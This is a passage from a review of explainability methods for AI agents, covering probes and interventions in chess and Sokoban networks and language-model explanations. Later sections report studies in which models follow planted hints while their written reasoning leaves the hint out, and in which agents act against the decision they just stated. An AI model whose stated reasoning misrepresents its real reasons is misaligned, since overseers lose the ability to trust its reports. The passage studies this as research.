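where $x$ is its position, $v$ is its velocity and a positive force pushes it to the right. At rest at $x = -0.573$, the force is −0.51, so the car moves away from its goal. Once it is rolling to the right faster than about 0.013, the same formula pushes it to the right. The formula gives the exact force at every moment, but a reader has to know about the hill and the momentum to see the point of the first push. STRIPS, by contrast, recorded why its robot had to leave the room.

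The truck's rule has the same gap. Its threshold of one third depends on the road taking 5 hours. If repairs cut the travel time to 4 hours, the threshold should drop to one sixth. But the rule doesn't include the travel time, so a dispatcher reading it can't tell that it is out of date.

Rieder and colleagues add a third tree, which shows some of what could happen if the agent took a blocked action. In their example, a vehicle is at position 3 and an obstacle at position 7. If the vehicle keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, and from there even braking leads to a collision within two steps. Computing this tree requires a model of the task, and it explains only why the shield blocks an action, not how the network chooses among the permitted ones.

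## Finding concepts and plans inside a network

A decision tree that imitates a neural network can misdescribe it, and one that replaces the network often performs worse. Some researchers therefore study the network itself. They think the real reason for a move is in the computation that produced it, and that people can learn to understand that computation.

Each layer of a network turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. Researchers can record and change any of these activations, but nobody labels them during training. An engineer might see that one of them is 0.2 without knowing whether it stands for the chance of a closure, the time of day or nothing people have a name for.

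### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model that predicts a concept from a network's activations. To look for the closure chance in the truck's network, an engineer would record the activations on many mornings and fit a weighted sum of them to the forecast. If the sum also predicts the forecast on new mornings, the activations contain that information. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one might compute the concept on its own.

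A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe found. Suppose the truck's network has just two activations before its output, the closure chance $h_1$ and the road's travel time $h_2$, and calculates

$$Q(\text{bridge}) = 7 - 6h_1, \qquad Q(\text{road}) = 10 - h_2$$

Suppose also that the network trained only in summer has the same two activations but gives $h_1$ a weight of 0, so the bridge is always worth 7. A probe would find the closure chance in both networks. A dispatcher who heard about the probe might conclude that both agents take closures into account, when only one does.

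An engineer can tell the two apart by changing the activations and checking whether the behaviour changes too. On a morning when the closure chance is 0.2, the engineer raises $h_1$ to 0.5. In the first network, the value of the bridge drops from 5.8 to 4.0 and the agent switches to the road. In the second, nothing changes. If the new activation comes from the same network's run on a different input, researchers call this kind of intervention activation patching.

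Interventions can also mislead, because almost any large change to a network's activations will disturb its behaviour. Careful researchers therefore compare them with changes of similar size that should have no particular effect.

### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without using human games. Its network suggests moves and predicts the result, and a Monte Carlo tree search uses both to choose a move. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human chess concepts in the network. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and wrote 116 more. The concepts ranged from whether a player has both bishops to how safe the king is.

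For a concept $c$ and the activations $z_d$ of layer $d$, they fitted a probe with weights $w$ and a constant $b$ by minimising

$$\sum_{\text{positions}} \left( w^{\top} z_d + b - c \right)^2 + \lambda \sum_i |w_i|$$

The first part is the prediction error. The second pushes most of the weights to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games for each probe, and repeated this for each of the network's 20 layers at many points during a million training steps. This gave a chart for each concept showing when it appears in training and in which layer. The charts also include probes of the raw board and of the untrained network, which show how well a probe does without anything the network has learned.

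Many concepts were hard to predict until about 32,000 training steps. After that, probe accuracy rose quickly over the first ten layers or so and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also used human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. The difference in pieces mattered early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. After 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those in chess books.

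Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the version trained for 16,000 steps valued pieces crudely, the one trained for 32,000 valued them soundly, and later versions mainly improved in king safety and attack. His assessment agrees well with the probes and is useful evidence because it is based on the network's play.

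McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probes show correlation, not causation. For example, they probed for "imbalance", a Stockfish measure of how the two sides' pieces compare in combination. Probes could detect it in the network's early layers but not in the last one, and it contributed almost nothing to predictions of the network's evaluation. The network seems to compute something close to imbalance without using it directly to judge a position.

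A probe also finds only concepts that somebody thought to look for. During training, AlphaZero's activations matched Stockfish's measure of threats increasingly well at first, then less well as AlphaZero became stronger. The later layers contained many patterns that the researchers couldn't explain.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts without naming them first. They started from AlphaZero's search tree, which contains the line of play it preferred and worse lines that it also examined. If the preferred line serves some purpose, such as giving the pieces more freedom, something in the activations should be higher along it. They represent a concept as a list of numbers $v$, one per activation, and look for the simplest list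 that meets this condition at every step $t$:

$$\min \sum_i |v_i| \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top} z_t^{+} \geq v^{\top} z_t^{-}$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ are the activations along the preferred line and $z_t^{-}$ are those along a worse one. The calculation needs some margin between the two, because otherwise a list of zeros would meet every condition. For plans meant to prevent something, the inequality is reversed.

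This produces many candidates, and some are familiar or apply to only one position. To find advanced concepts, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of the network, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

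A novelty test removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The researchers recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, and kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than patterns from the grandmasters' games. Because the test compares only the games played, it might keep an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play.

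Four grandmasters, all of whom had held a world championship title, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, three or four each. They solved about four puzzles per concept, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
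| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error seems too small, because with eight gains, three ties and two losses it should be at least 0.3. The average gain is therefore less certain than reported.

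The larger weakness is that the human study had no control group. The network students had to beat students trained on random positions, but no grandmasters studied random AlphaZero games. Schut and colleagues recognise that the puzzles may simply have primed the players to look for strange moves, though they consider this less likely with such experienced players. They fairly call the study a proof of concept, and it is encouraging for people who hope to learn strategy from a system stronger than any human.

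It is less clear that the grandmasters received an explanation. The internal analysis selected the examples but gave no written description of a concept, so the players had to work out the idea from positions and AlphaZero's continuations. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, the weakness lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, but Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be clear what the bishop puzzle has in common with others on the same concept.

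### Look-ahead in a chess network

AlphaZero's search tree records the sequences of moves it searched, but a network on its own leaves no such record. It might look ahead internally, or it might recognise good moves from patterns on the board. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated this in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. They switched off the search and studied only the network, which chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers.

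Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, which makes it easier to interpret. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move, even though neither the knight nor the pawn goes there.

The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version of it doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original board, replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed board, and measured the drop in the log odds of the correct move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability Leela gives that move.

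In layer 10, replacing the activations for the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares of the first and third moves and the one where the board had changed, replacing the activations for the most sensitive square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found that one of about 1.5 million attention weights, which control how much each square draws on the others, carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting this weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Other parts of the network specialise in how a knight, bishop or rook moves. When the researchers blocked those parts from passing on the consequences of the third move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60%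 of the puzzles that continued beyond that move. Blocking the parts for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, a probe predicted the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The interventions make this convincing because they show that the network's choice depends on information at the squares of future moves. But the puzzles were difficult positions that Leela gets right, so the results don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports evidence that it does consider several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

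### Plans in a box-pushing game

The clearest evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by trial and error, without being given a planning model or a search procedure.

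They trained probes on the activations for each square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer to each. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The arrows became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps before acting, as one would expect if it was still working on its plan.

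To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. A probe has a set of weights $w_k$ for each answer $k$, and adding these to the activations $g_{x,y}$ of a square should make the network represent that answer there:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In the truck example, this would be like adding "never" to the bridge. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The control used random weights of similar size.

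| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent walks the long way | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Same, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Agent pushes a box the long way | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Same, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The agent's behaviour clearly depends on these representations, although the 200 levels of each type were reflections and rotations of only 25 designs. Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on them. Their evidence for evaluation is weaker than the rest because it consists mainly of examples in which the arrows first trace an obvious route that doesn't work, then change to a longer one that does.

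Looking inside a network can also explain behaviour that seems pointless. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Its plan improves over the first few steps, and the circling gives the network more time to compute before the agent pushes a box. The paper also reports that the internal plan predicts the agent's actions about 50 steps ahead.

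Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further and worked out part of how the network plans. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations that matches the board. In a channel for "right", for example, a square has a high activation if the agent will push a box right from there, so a person can read the plan without a probe. The network starts short pieces of path at the boxes and the targets, and its weights extend them one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations. When a path runs into an obstacle, these spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can replace it.

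The researchers tested this account by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which reduced the share by 41.3%. They then used the account to improve the network. It had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but after they multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a level of 40 by 40. They probably would not have found that change if the account were wrong. The account is incomplete, since 21 of the 96 channels have no clear meaning.

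### Rhymes chosen before the line

Language models write one word at a time, but they could still choose a rhyme before they reach the end of a line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its method identifies patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts and traces how they influence one another.

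Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* describes a poem in which one line ended with "grab it". At the line break, the model already represented rhyming words, including "rabbit", and it then wrote a line that led to "rabbit". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a discussion by one of the researchers, gives a smaller example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, the model has to anticipate "astronomer" to write "An" instead of "A".

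The researchers also tested their conclusions by changing the model's internal states. In a simple case from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model represented Texas internally before answering Austin. When they replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

This network is much larger and more general than the ones that play Sokoban, so the result makes it less likely that internal planning is peculiar to board games. But planning a rhyme requires looking only a few words ahead. *Language model mysteries revealed*, a newsletter summary of the work, also notes that the methods capture only part of the model's computation. The findings come from the model's activations, not from its own account of its reasoning, which may differ from what the activations show.

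### A solution found and then overridden

Even a correct account of a network's look-ahead may not explain its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) returned to Leela to see which move it would play if it stopped partway through. They used a technique called the logit lens, which feeds the activations of each layer directly into the part of the network that chooses the move.

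Using almost the same criteria as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer of Leela chose the right move but the final output was wrong, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. A middle layer might sometimes have been right by luck, so they repeated the earlier look-ahead experiments on the unsolved puzzles. The network still represented the correct future moves, and these still affected the probability of the correct first move, so it had looked ahead properly before playing a different move.

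The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The researchers measured how strongly each layer is biased towards concepts such as king safety and threats, and found that the late layers are increasingly biased towards safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counter this bias, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. Because most of the solutions are sacrifices, any push towards aggressive play would probably solve some of the puzzles, but the result is still good evidence that a bias towards safety can override the moves found by look-ahead.

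Jenner and colleagues could not have seen this, because they studied only puzzles that Leela solved. In the puzzles it failed, the line of play that the network represents supports a different move from the quiet one it chose. The part of the network that predicts the result also rated the position after the correct move higher in 97.0% of these puzzles. Someone who knew only the earlier results might still look for a line that justified the quiet move, but the reason for it is closer to a habit that usually works and fails in unusual positions.

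### From a mechanism to an explanation

A dispatcher can't do much with the knowledge that an activation represents the closure chance. An engineer could make this more useful by raising the activation until the truck switches to the road, which happens at a closure chance of one third. But the engineer could get the same answer more easily by changing the forecast given to the network. Looking inside the network is more valuable for finding things that are not in the input, such as a route the agent has planned but not yet taken.

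The Sokoban arrows come closest to something a user could act on. They show where the agent plans to push each box, including later steps that a saliency map leaves out, so a person could stop the agent before a push that would make the level unsolvable. The arrows don't show why the agent prefers that plan to another, unless someone also traces how the plan formed. The studies of Leela and the Sokoban agents didn't test whether such displays help people predict or correct an agent.

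The networks in those studies are also unusually easy to interpret. Leela has separate activations for each square of the chessboard, and the Sokoban networks keep the layout of the maze from layer to layer, so researchers knew where to look for a future move. A network that routes trucks from a list of forecasts and travel times may have no such map. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they say it remains open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

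## Explanations written by language models

A dispatcher can't read a network's activations and may not want to read a decision tree or a list of goal conflicts. A language model can answer in ordinary words and then take a follow-up question. Some researchers think an explanation should be this kind of exchange. Fouilhé and colleagues describe explaining as clearing up another party's particular difficulty, and point out that one answer often raises the next question. For example, a dispatcher who hears that the bridge is quicker on average may ask what "on average" covers, and only then learn about the closures. In Fouilhé and colleagues' study of the parent's afternoon, about half of the conversations with the language model went beyond a single question and answer.

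How much to trust such an explanation depends on what information the language model has. It may be describing another agent from the outside, passing questions to a planner that computes the answers, or giving reasons for its own actions.

### Describing another agent

HIGHLIGHTS shows people clips of an agent and leaves them to find the pattern. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) uses a language model to find it instead. A program turns everything the agent sees and does into sentences. After 50 runs, GPT-4-turbo reads the whole log and writes ten summaries, and the program keeps a fairly typical one. The agents moved through small grid worlds, for example to find a key and unlock a door. According to one summary, an agent that could see only nearby squares followed the wall on its right.

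Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two-minute videos of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With half credit for partial matches, the language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, and the students accepted 82% of the language model's points. All six rejected the statement that one agent "frequently checks for walls", which the model had apparently invented. But the students had seen two minutes of video, while the model had read 50 runs, so some of the other rejected points may be true.

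Admoni and colleagues then compared the text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos in a study of 192 people, 75.5% of whom preferred the text. Participants also had to match a summary to one of three short videos of different agents. Half used text summaries and half used video summaries, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognised the agent.

The participants' comments suggest that readers may mistake a language model's guess for the agent's actual reason. One participant wrote that the text explained why the agent turned corners at random, and another believed it had revealed the agent's code. The language model was given only a log of observations, actions and rewards, so any reason it gave was a guess. If it were given a log from the truck's agent that trained only in summer, it might well write a sensible reason that wasn't the agent's, such as that the agent takes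 the bridge because closures are rare.

Chess commentary is easier to verify because an engine can check many of its claims. *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models* (2024) gives a language model concepts from a chess-playing model and reports that the resulting commentary is at least as good as human commentary. It also introduces an automatic judge for such commentary. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng et al., 2026) shows that this judge gave 4.9 out of 5 to a fluent comment in which two of the three main claims contained errors.

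Hebbar and colleagues break each comment into claims small enough to check. According to one comment, a queen move to e4 centralises the queen, attacks the bishop on b4 and prepares to enter along the e-file. The move does centralise the queen, but it doesn't attack b4, and a pawn on e5 blocks the file. GPT-5.4 checks the claims, with access to Stockfish and other chess tools. In GPT-5.4's own commentary on 325 positions, 22.0% of the checkable claims were wrong when it wrote without the tools, and 9.2% when it wrote with them.

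The tools helped less with choosing what to mention. An engine can correct a false statement about the board without showing which of the many true statements explains the move. On the 125 positions with expert notes, GPT-5.4 covered 44.6% of the experts' ideas without tools and 44.0% with them. Two other models improved a good deal, but the best result, from Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools, was only 60.9%.

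*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tests whether an explanation holds beyond the boards it was written for. Press and Golubev take a position in which Stockfish prefers one move to another and have the engine play on after each. They show a language model four boards where the advantage survived and four where it didn't, and ask it to write a short program that returns "true" only for the first group. They then run the program on 24 new boards: eight where the advantage survived, eight that followed the weaker move, and eight that followed the better move but lost the advantage later. The program's score is the lowest of its accuracies on these three groups.

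When Press and Golubev asked Fable 5 directly, its score averaged 3.1% over 100 positions. One of its programs required only that White's queen be on d1 and Black's on a5, which was just as true of boards where the advantage was gone. Their method, BinProp, first has the model collect general ideas, such as being ahead in material. It keeps those that occur more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones, then picks the ideas that best fit the move. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6%.

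The improvement is large, but the scores don't give the share of moves that a model explains well. A program that flipped a coin for each board would average about 35%. Real explanations can score lower because boards from the same line of play look alike, so a bad idea tends to fail on a whole group at once. Fifteen titled chess players also compared explanations from the two methods and chose BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so it includes an even split. Press and Golubev also state that their score does not measure whether an explanation matches the engine's reasoning.

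### Passing the question to a planner

Fouilhé and colleagues keep the language model out of the planning altogether. When the parent in their study asks how to find time to cook dinner, the system answers in four steps:

1. A language model classifies this as a "how" question and matches "cook dinner" to a goal on the planner's list.
2. If the goal isn't on the list, another language model writes it as a formula. "Never bring kids shopping" becomes $\Box \neg\, \text{at}(\text{kid}, \text{store})$, where $\Box$ means "at every step" and $\neg$ means "not".
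3. An ordinary program computes the minimal correction sets. Here the only one is the children's match.
4. A language model receives this result with the parent's original question and puts the answer into words.

The language models in these steps are all copies of GPT-4.1-mini with different instructions. Another copy suggests questions, because people in a pilot study had trouble thinking of any. In the main study, participants took 62% of their questions from these suggestions. The study didn't test step 2, which the researchers switched off so that everyone had the same goals.

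The people who used the language model scored about as well as those with the question forms, and asked only half as many questions, 11.4 on average against 22.8. But one question, such as "Can I add any other goals?", can require a separate computation for every goal, and their questions triggered about 42 computations each. They also rated the explanations as significantly more helpful than the form users did. Language model users who asked more questions tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.33), but form users did not. This could mean that asking more questions in conversation helped people plan better, or just that keen participants both asked more and planned better.

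A learned agent has no planner to query, but a language model can still choose one of the methods from earlier sections to answer a question. *TalkToAgent* (2025) does this for an agent that controls a system of four tanks, matching each question to a suitable explanation tool, such as one that computes what would have happened under another action. The user has to specify that action, so the language model doesn't solve the problem of questions that leave the alternative unstated.

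### When the language model is the agent

Many agents are now language models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Every action then comes with an explanation without extra work, but that explanation may not give the real reason for the action.

Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, tests this in poker, where simple arithmetic gives a reference decision. The agent estimates its equity, meaning its chance of winning the hand, and compares it with the pot odds:

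$$\text{pot odds} = \frac{\text{cost of staying in}}{\text{pot} + \text{cost of staying in}}$$

A player who must pay 10 to stay in a pot of 50 has pot odds of 10/60, or 0.167. The rule is to fold if the equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. The agent had to write down its equity and pot odds, the rule and its decision before acting.

Claude Haiku 4.5's action contradicted the decision it had just stated only 0.7% of the time. An automatic reading of free-form reasoning had given a figure of 26.4%, mainly because the program picked out actions that the agent had considered but not chosen.

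The step from the reasoning to the decision was less reliable. Across 1,928 decisions, Wang could trace 653 of Haiku's errors. In a third of these, the numbers were about right and the rule was correct, but the decision didn't follow from them. In one hand, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167, which should have led to a raise, but Haiku called. Almost all errors of this kind were too cautious. They made up only 8.4% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's traceable errors.

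Wang describes these cases as the agent contradicting its own rule, although the prompt supplied the rule and required the agent to repeat it. After calling, Haiku also wrote that its hand had only marginal strength against several opponents, which may be closer to its real reason than the rule it repeated. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, such contradictions fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of all decisions.

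*TriEx* (2026) also checks the statements of game-playing language models against reference figures such as pot odds, and finds that their explanations become less faithful as the situation gets more complicated. Such checks can expose contradictions, but an explanation without contradictions may still have had no influence on the action. To test for influence, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the action changes. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in text-based grid worlds in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*. They cut the beginning of the reasoning from one decision, pasted it into another and made the agent act at once. The agent's action followed the pasted reasoning, which shows that the text affects what the agent does. However, changes in its reported beliefs did not consistently explain changes in its preferred action.

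Quality scores for explanations usually don't measure whether an explanation reflects how the model made its choice. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) has a judge rate each explanation for errors about the board, errors about chess concepts and fluency, with an engine's check of the main line. A model could get a perfect score for a justification that had nothing to do with its choice.

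### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A model's written reasoning can influence its answer and still omit something else that affected the answer. To test for this, researchers usually ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026).

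Young repeated the test on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a hint claiming that they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

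These rates are hard to compare across studies. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, almost twice the figure from Chen and colleagues, perhaps because the hints were blunter. Classifying the same responses a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. A replication from Redwood Research, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, also failed to reproduce the older DeepSeek-R1 numbers. It found that Claude 3 Opus, used as the judge, identified much less acknowledgement than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same transcripts.

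The replication covered thirty models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Every model followed some of the hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models hardly use such hints any more, which would make the test useless. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them. But many of the newest models show only a summary of their reasoning, which may leave out a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

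People who read only the final answer learn even less. Young searched for words related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that reasoning and answer diverged on the hint in 55.4% of cases.

Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete, not unfaithful. A network's computation is spread over many parts at once, so any written explanation has to leave something out. In some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness.

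The distinction is fair, but an explanation that omits the hint still doesn't show why the model chose B rather than A, because the hint is the only thing that changed between the two answers. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found something similar by comparing reasoning texts. When a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its reasoning was nearly as similar as when it gave the same answer twice. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. Reasoning that fits either answer can't explain the choice between them. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests one way this could happen, in which the hint slightly biases many sentences but is never mentioned.

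### Errors that survive grounding

The main reply to this objection is to have something other than the language model compute the answer. If a planner finds that the road returns 0.8 less than the bridge, anyone can check the language model's explanation against the planner's output. This makes a language model that reports a planner's results easier to defend than an agent's account of itself, but several kinds of error can still go unnoticed.

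If the language model misinterprets a question, the system may compute a correct answer to a different one. Fouilhé and colleagues reviewed 100 questions from their study and found that the language model had translated 91 correctly. In some of the failures, it treated a new question as a follow-up and replied from the earlier conversation without running a new computation. Lu and colleagues used a language model to answer questions about a search tree, and it identified the action the user was asking about in only 15 of 21 cases.

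The wording can also distort a correct result. In Lu and colleagues' example with two different risks for the same move, the answer cites the lower one, 34.1%, as a reason to reject that move, even though the agent's chosen move has a risk of 58.4%. A reader could check this against the tree, but one who needs the explanation probably won't. Fouilhé and colleagues did not measure how often their final wording matched the computed result.

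Omissions are harder to catch, because every sentence in an incomplete explanation may pass the check. "The bridge takes 2 hours when it is open, and the road takes 5" is true and agrees with the planner, but a dispatcher who reads only this will not expect closures. The chess results suggest that omissions are common, since access to an engine removed more than half of GPT-5.4's false claims but did not improve its coverage of the experts' ideas.

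### Runs too long to read

An agent built on a language model usually has no planner's output to compare its explanation with, but it leaves a log of its actions. A person can read the whole log of a short task, but agents now work for hours or days, so somebody has to decide which parts to read.

In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for this from the UK AI Security Institute. They tried it on an agent that had to research a machine-learning problem and write a paper about it. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.7, made 554 tool calls, started 79 helper agents and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run produced almost 13 million tokens (words or pieces of words), 89% of them in the helpers' work.

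Transect puts two kinds of information on one timeline. An ordinary program extracts recorded facts, such as when the operator wrote and when a helper started. A language model reads each of the main agent's 580 outputs and labels it with an activity, such as designing an experiment or writing up. Every entry links to its place in the log, so a reviewer can check it.

Only two of the 580 outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses, while reviewing and writing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens. The agent may have formed more ideas than this count suggests. Pilditch and colleagues point out that each output gets only one main label, so ideas formed in passing would not show up. The language model labeled every output five times and gave the same label each time for 81.7% of them. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but they could be consistently wrong, and nobody had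 compared them with labels from human experts.

Readers can also misread the log, because Transect labels a helper by what the main agent asked it to do, which may not be what it did. In one case, a helper told to fix five major and four minor faults opened the review that listed them, but only its later edits could show which faults it fixed. The record also had gaps because the analysis of shared files missed some commands and direct messages between agents.

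Some checks don't require interpreting the agent. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the references in the finished paper and could not confirm 18 of 46, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same problem. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) applies the same principle to a language model that compares several long runs. The model's instructions are to search the log for each key claim and read what the tools returned, rather than rely on an agent's reasoning or final answer.

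*LongSearchEval* (2026) instead works backward from the result. It checks the answers that an agent found on the web, then flags places in the log that may have led to the wrong ones. This saves a lot of reading, but it finds only problems that affected the final answer. A reviewer who worked backward from errors in the agent's paper would have found the doubtful references, but might never have noticed how rarely the agent seemed to form a hypothesis.

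## Whether explanations help people predict, judge and decide

Researchers who test explanations on people disagree about what an explanation should help with. A reviewer searching a long log for an agent's mistakes needs something different from a dispatcher who only wants to know which way the truck will go. Most tests measure one of four things: whether people can predict the agent's actions, describe how it works, find its faults, or make better decisions themselves.

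Someone can have one of these abilities without the others. A dispatcher who has watched the truck's agent that trained only in summer for a month can predict it perfectly, because it always takes the bridge, but may never notice that it ignores closures. A dispatcher who does notice still has to work out when to overrule it. With the properly trained agent, someone might correctly describe how it weighs hours against damage and still not know which route it will choose when the chance of a closure is 0.3 and the two routes are almost equally good.

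Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should measure what people can do with an explanation rather than rely on whether they say it helped. They compare several tests, all with drawbacks. Predicting the agent's next action is easy to score, but an agent may take thousands of actions, so knowing one reveals little about its goal. This test also can't be used with explanations that mention the next action, since they would give away the answer. Picking the agent's goal from a list covers a longer period, but researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Researchers can also score the results of people and an agent working as a team, but a team may do well without any explanation. Baier and colleagues report that the planning group at the Dagstuhl seminar suggested a "teach-back"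 test, in which people explain the solution to someone else or solve a similar problem on their own.

### The 4-Towers game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, measured prediction and description in the same experiment. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game the researchers had built. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map and must attack one of four quadrants each turn. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses them for damage to its allies or itself.

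The agent had learned a separate Q-value for each of six kinds of reward, so the researchers could display reward bars for every possible attack. They also made saliency maps by changing one property of an object at a time, such as its health or whether it was a friend or enemy, and recording how much each bar changed. One group of participants saw only the game, a second also saw the maps, a third saw the game and the bars, and a fourth saw all three.

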